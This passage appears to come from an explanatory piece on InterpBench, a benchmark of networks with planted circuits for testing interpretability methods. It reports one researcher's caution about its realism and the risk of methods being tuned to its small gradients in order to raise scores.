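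Planting a circuit in a larger network may address this problem, but it raises doubts about realism. In an online exchange about InterpBench, the researcher Zach Furman said that researchers who train a model realistically don't know whether it learned the intended algorithm, while those who force it to learn one have to worry about whether the algorithm and the training are realistic. Furman considered tests with known answers very valuable, but warned against treating InterpBench like a benchmark of model capabilities, where developers simply try to raise scores.

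InterpBench's networks have small gradients, so someone could raise a method's score by adapting it to small gradients without making it better at finding circuits in ordinary networks.
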